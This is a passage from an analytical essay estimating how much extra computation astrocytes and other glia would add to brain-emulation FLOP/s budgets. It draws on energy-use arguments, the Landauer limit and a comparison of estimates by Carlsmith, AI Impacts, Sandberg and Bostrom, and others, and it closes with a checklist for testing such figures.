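The 3% is less exact than it looks. White matter is full of axons whose cell bodies lie in gray matter, and the equations would count the axons' energy use as that of the other cells, making the figure too high. *Cognitive demand as a neurometabolic stress test in diabetes-associated cognitive impairment* warns that the reaction measured by the scan can run in both directions, so its speed may not equal the rate at which cells make new ATP. Any resulting error would change the 3% only if it were proportionally different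 in gray and white matter.

The 3% figure is also an average over all non-neuronal cells, including those of blood vessels. If the brain's 20 billion astrocytes used all the energy assigned to its 84.6 billion non-neuronal cells, each astrocyte would use 3% × 84.6 ÷ 20 = 13% as much as a neuron. This extreme case shows how far an astrocyte's energy use could depart from the average.

Later estimates put the neurons' share of the brain's energy demand at roughly 80% to 90%, which leaves a small part for other cells, though more than the 2001 calculation did. Measurements of fuel intake are harder to interpret. Under one hypothesis, astrocytes take in glucose, turn it into lactate and pass the lactate to neurons, so an astrocyte's fuel intake would overstate its own energy use. Neuroscience News' *Study Sheds New Light on Brain’s Source of Power* describes imaging in mice and human brain cells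 in which neurons directly took up more of a glucose-like tracer than astrocytes did. The neurons took up more when stimulated and less under anesthesia. This supports the view that neurons are the main users of energy, but it does not give a figure for astrocytes.

### Why a cheap signal can be expensive to simulate

AI Impacts' *Glial Signaling*, a short analysis by an AI forecasting research group, treats glia's low energy use as mild evidence that they compute no more than neurons. Energy is scarce in the brain, which makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its resting energy. If glia could do comparable work with much less energy, we would expect the brain to be mostly glia. Carlsmith finds this a persuasive reason to think neurons are the more central signaling cells.

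The argument about the division of labor is reasonable but has one gap. Astrocyte signals use little energy partly because they are slow and local, so the brain could not replace neurons with astrocytes in tasks that need answers within milliseconds. Sending signals quickly and over longer distances takes more energy. In Attwell and Laughlin's figures, 82% of the energy for a single spike goes to carrying it along the branches of the axon. A simulation needs almost no computation for that part, since it can deliver a spike by adding a number to a total.

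Calcium signals inside a cell, by contrast, can use little energy. Attwell and Laughlin estimated that one in a dendritic spine, the small bump on a neuron that receives a synapse, uses about 3,000 ATP. The signal relies on the same IP3 chemistry as the main astrocyte pathway. Remaking 72 molecules of IP3 takes 2 ATP each, and pumping 2,890 calcium ions back into storage takes 1 ATP each. The total is small because the spine is tiny and has few signaling molecules.

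As an example, we can apply that figure to a rat astrocyte. Suppose it has 27,000 separate leaflet regions, the upper estimate from the anatomy. Suppose also that each region has the volume of a spine, 0.12 cubic micrometers, and produces one similar calcium event every ten seconds.

- **Energy:** 27,000 × 3,000 ÷ 10 = 8.1e6 ATP per second, or 0.25% of what a neuron and its glial cell use
- **Computation:** 27,000 × 100 FLOP × 10 updates per second = 2.7e7 FLOP/s, or 2,700 times the 10,000 FLOP/s that the central baseline allows per neuron

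Even if the regions were ten times larger, the signals would use only 2.5% of the brain's energy budget, so the brain could run the most detailed microdomain signals without a noticeable effect on its energy use. Carlsmith points out more generally that modeling a process that uses very little energy can still take a great many FLOP/s.

Carlsmith's limit method uses Landauer's principle to set an upper limit on computation. The principle gives the least energy needed to erase one bit of information, about 3e-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts. If glia received 5% of that, or 1 watt, they could erase at most 3e20 bits per second. Assuming that every FLOP erases at least one bit, glia could perform at most 3e20 FLOP/s, which is thousands of times higher than the largest of the four whole-brain budgets.

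The energy evidence counts against the idea that astrocytes do most of the brain's processing, but we can't use it to determine whether a model needs one value per astrocyte or thousands.

### What earlier estimates concluded

Carlsmith bases his conclusion mainly on an argument that Amodei suggested. The brain has about as many glia as neurons, so if an average glial cell needed as many FLOP/s as an average neuron, including glia would probably raise the estimate by less than a factor of two. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording also allowed that glia could add a factor of two, but thought the rest of the estimate was probably wrong by many orders of magnitude anyway. Zador considered glia very important for understanding disease but did not believe they were important to computing in the brain.

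AI Impacts concluded that glia may increase the brain's capacity for signaling "by a small factor". Besides energy use, it based this on the similar numbers of glia and neurons and on the slowness of calcium waves. In a rat retina left in the back of the eye, Newman and Zahs measured waves at 13.8 micrometers per second, slower than in their isolated tissue and about a million times slower than a spike. But a model can reproduce a slow wave by adding a delay, and the wave's speed is little evidence of how many separate signals each cell contains. AI Impacts acknowledged that further research might find glial signals that carry much more information.

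Sandberg and Bostrom forecast that glia would raise storage needs at least tenfold and computing needs by far less, but only if glial processing proved significant and fine-grained. They rated the need to include glia as "possible", compared with "very likely" for short-term changes in synapses and for undiscovered neuromodulators. They expected including glia to add little difficulty.

The 2025 report on brain emulation by Zanichelli and colleagues concentrates on neurons' electrical activity, their connections and the molecules that distinguish types of cell and synapse. It lists glia among the factors that could prove necessary and describes their functional importance as poorly understood, but does not estimate how much computing they would add. A hardware estimate based only on neurons and synapses is therefore not an upper bound.

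The table compares these conclusions with the four worked budgets, as percentages of 1e15 FLOP/s. The worked figures leave out sensing and feedback, which would add about 20% using the middle of Carlsmith's ranges.

| Estimate | Addition to computation | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zador | Little or none | Glia have no important computing role |
| One control value per astrocyte | 0.2% | One slow signal per cell |
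| One Li-Rinzel set per astrocyte | 2% | One calcium level per cell |
| Carlsmith | Probably under 100% | A glial cell needs no more than a neuron |
| Kording | About 100% | A factor of two for glia |
| AI Impacts | A small factor | Similar cell numbers, slow signals, low energy use |
| 1,000 Li-Rinzel sets per astrocyte | 2,000% | Many separate regions, updated by a clock |
| One value per synapse | 1,000% to 10,000% | Every synapse separate, updated by a clock |
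| Sandberg and Bostrom | Far less than the tenfold rise in storage | Glia as detailed as neurons, but slower |
| Zanichelli and colleagues | No figure | Importance unknown |

Most published estimates agree that counting astrocytes adds modestly to the brain's computing power, but they are not independent. AI Impacts quotes Sandberg and Bostrom on speed, and Carlsmith credits AI Impacts with the energy argument. He also warns that the experts he interviewed were not a representative sample and may have leaned toward low estimates of the computing power required. All of these estimates except the 2025 report predate the discovery of calcium stores inside leaflets.

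### Where the disagreements come from

Estimating by cell count gives a modest figure because there are only about a fifth as many astrocytes as neurons. The central baseline allows 1e15 ÷ 1e11 = 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron. Giving each of 2e10 astrocytes the same amount adds 2e14 FLOP/s, or 20%. This is close to the 22% from the worked estimate, but it provides little confirmation because most of the worked total comes from sensing spikes and applying feedback, which the cell-count method leaves out.

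Carlsmith's estimate of "less than double" is also less likely to hold at the low end of his range. At 1e13 spikes through synapses per second, sensing and feedback take 2e13 FLOP/s. Adding this would triple the rounded low estimate of 1e13 FLOP/s, but would increase the unrounded sum of 3e13 by only two-thirds.

The budget with one value per synapse is far above Kording's factor of two, and nearly all of the gap comes from the update rate. Ten updates per second at 10 FLOP each take 100 FLOP/s per synapse, compared with 1 to 10 in the central baseline. If the model instead updated each value only when a spike arrived, 1e14 spikes per second at 10 FLOP each would add 1e15 FLOP/s, exactly doubling the baseline. A separate astrocyte signal at every synapse is therefore compatible with Kording's estimate, as long as those signals change only in response to spikes.

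Sandberg and Bostrom's tenfold increase in storage to include glia has a different source. Their detailed electrical model of the brain has 1e15 compartments. If glial compartments needed as much storage as neuronal ones, a tenfold increase would mean adding 9e15 compartments, or 450,000 for each of 2e10 astrocytes. That is at least ten times as many as ASTRO used for its detailed reconstruction of a single cell. A thousand compartments per astrocyte would add only 2e13, or 2%. Sandberg and Bostrom don't explain the factor of ten, but it would follow from the old belief that there are ten glia per neuron.

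Their expectation of a smaller rise in computation is better supported, partly because their baseline is so high. They estimate that a network of simple spiking neurons updated 1,000 times per second needs 1e18 FLOP/s, and that the detailed electrical model needs 1e22. One astrocyte value per synapse adds 1% to 10% to the 1e18 estimate, a thousandth of the percentage increase it adds to Carlsmith's central figure.

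Zador disagrees with the others about whether glia take part in computing. The zebrafish experiments are evidence that they do, but the shared running total the experiments suggest glia keep would hardly change a FLOP/s estimate, so one can accept Zador's budget while rejecting his view of glia.

Zanichelli and colleagues propose settling such questions by experiment. Researchers would collect as much detail as possible on worms, fruit flies and larval zebrafish, build emulations, and find out which details the emulations need. The zebrafish would be a good test of how much astrocyte detail is needed. If a model containing only neurons failed to reproduce the switch to passivity, researchers could add one slowly changing value for a large group of astroglia and see whether the model then reproduced it.

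### Checking someone else's figure

These questions apply to any published or proposed astrocyte term, large or small.

| Question | Sign that something has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| What does the model update separately? | Synapses per astrocyte times the number of astrocytes comes to more than 1e15 |
| How often does it update? | Calcium runs on the neurons' clock, with no fast signal to justify it |
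| What role does the astrocyte have? | Evidence about whole cells supports a budget for single synapses |
| What is the baseline? | A percentage appears without one, or compares detailed astrocytes with simple neurons |
| Does the figure include the links to synapses? | It leaves out sensing, or adds feedback that the learning budget already covers |
| Does it measure computation? | It converts a share of energy, storage or run time directly into FLOP/s |
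| Do other estimates support it independently? | They repeat one another's arguments |
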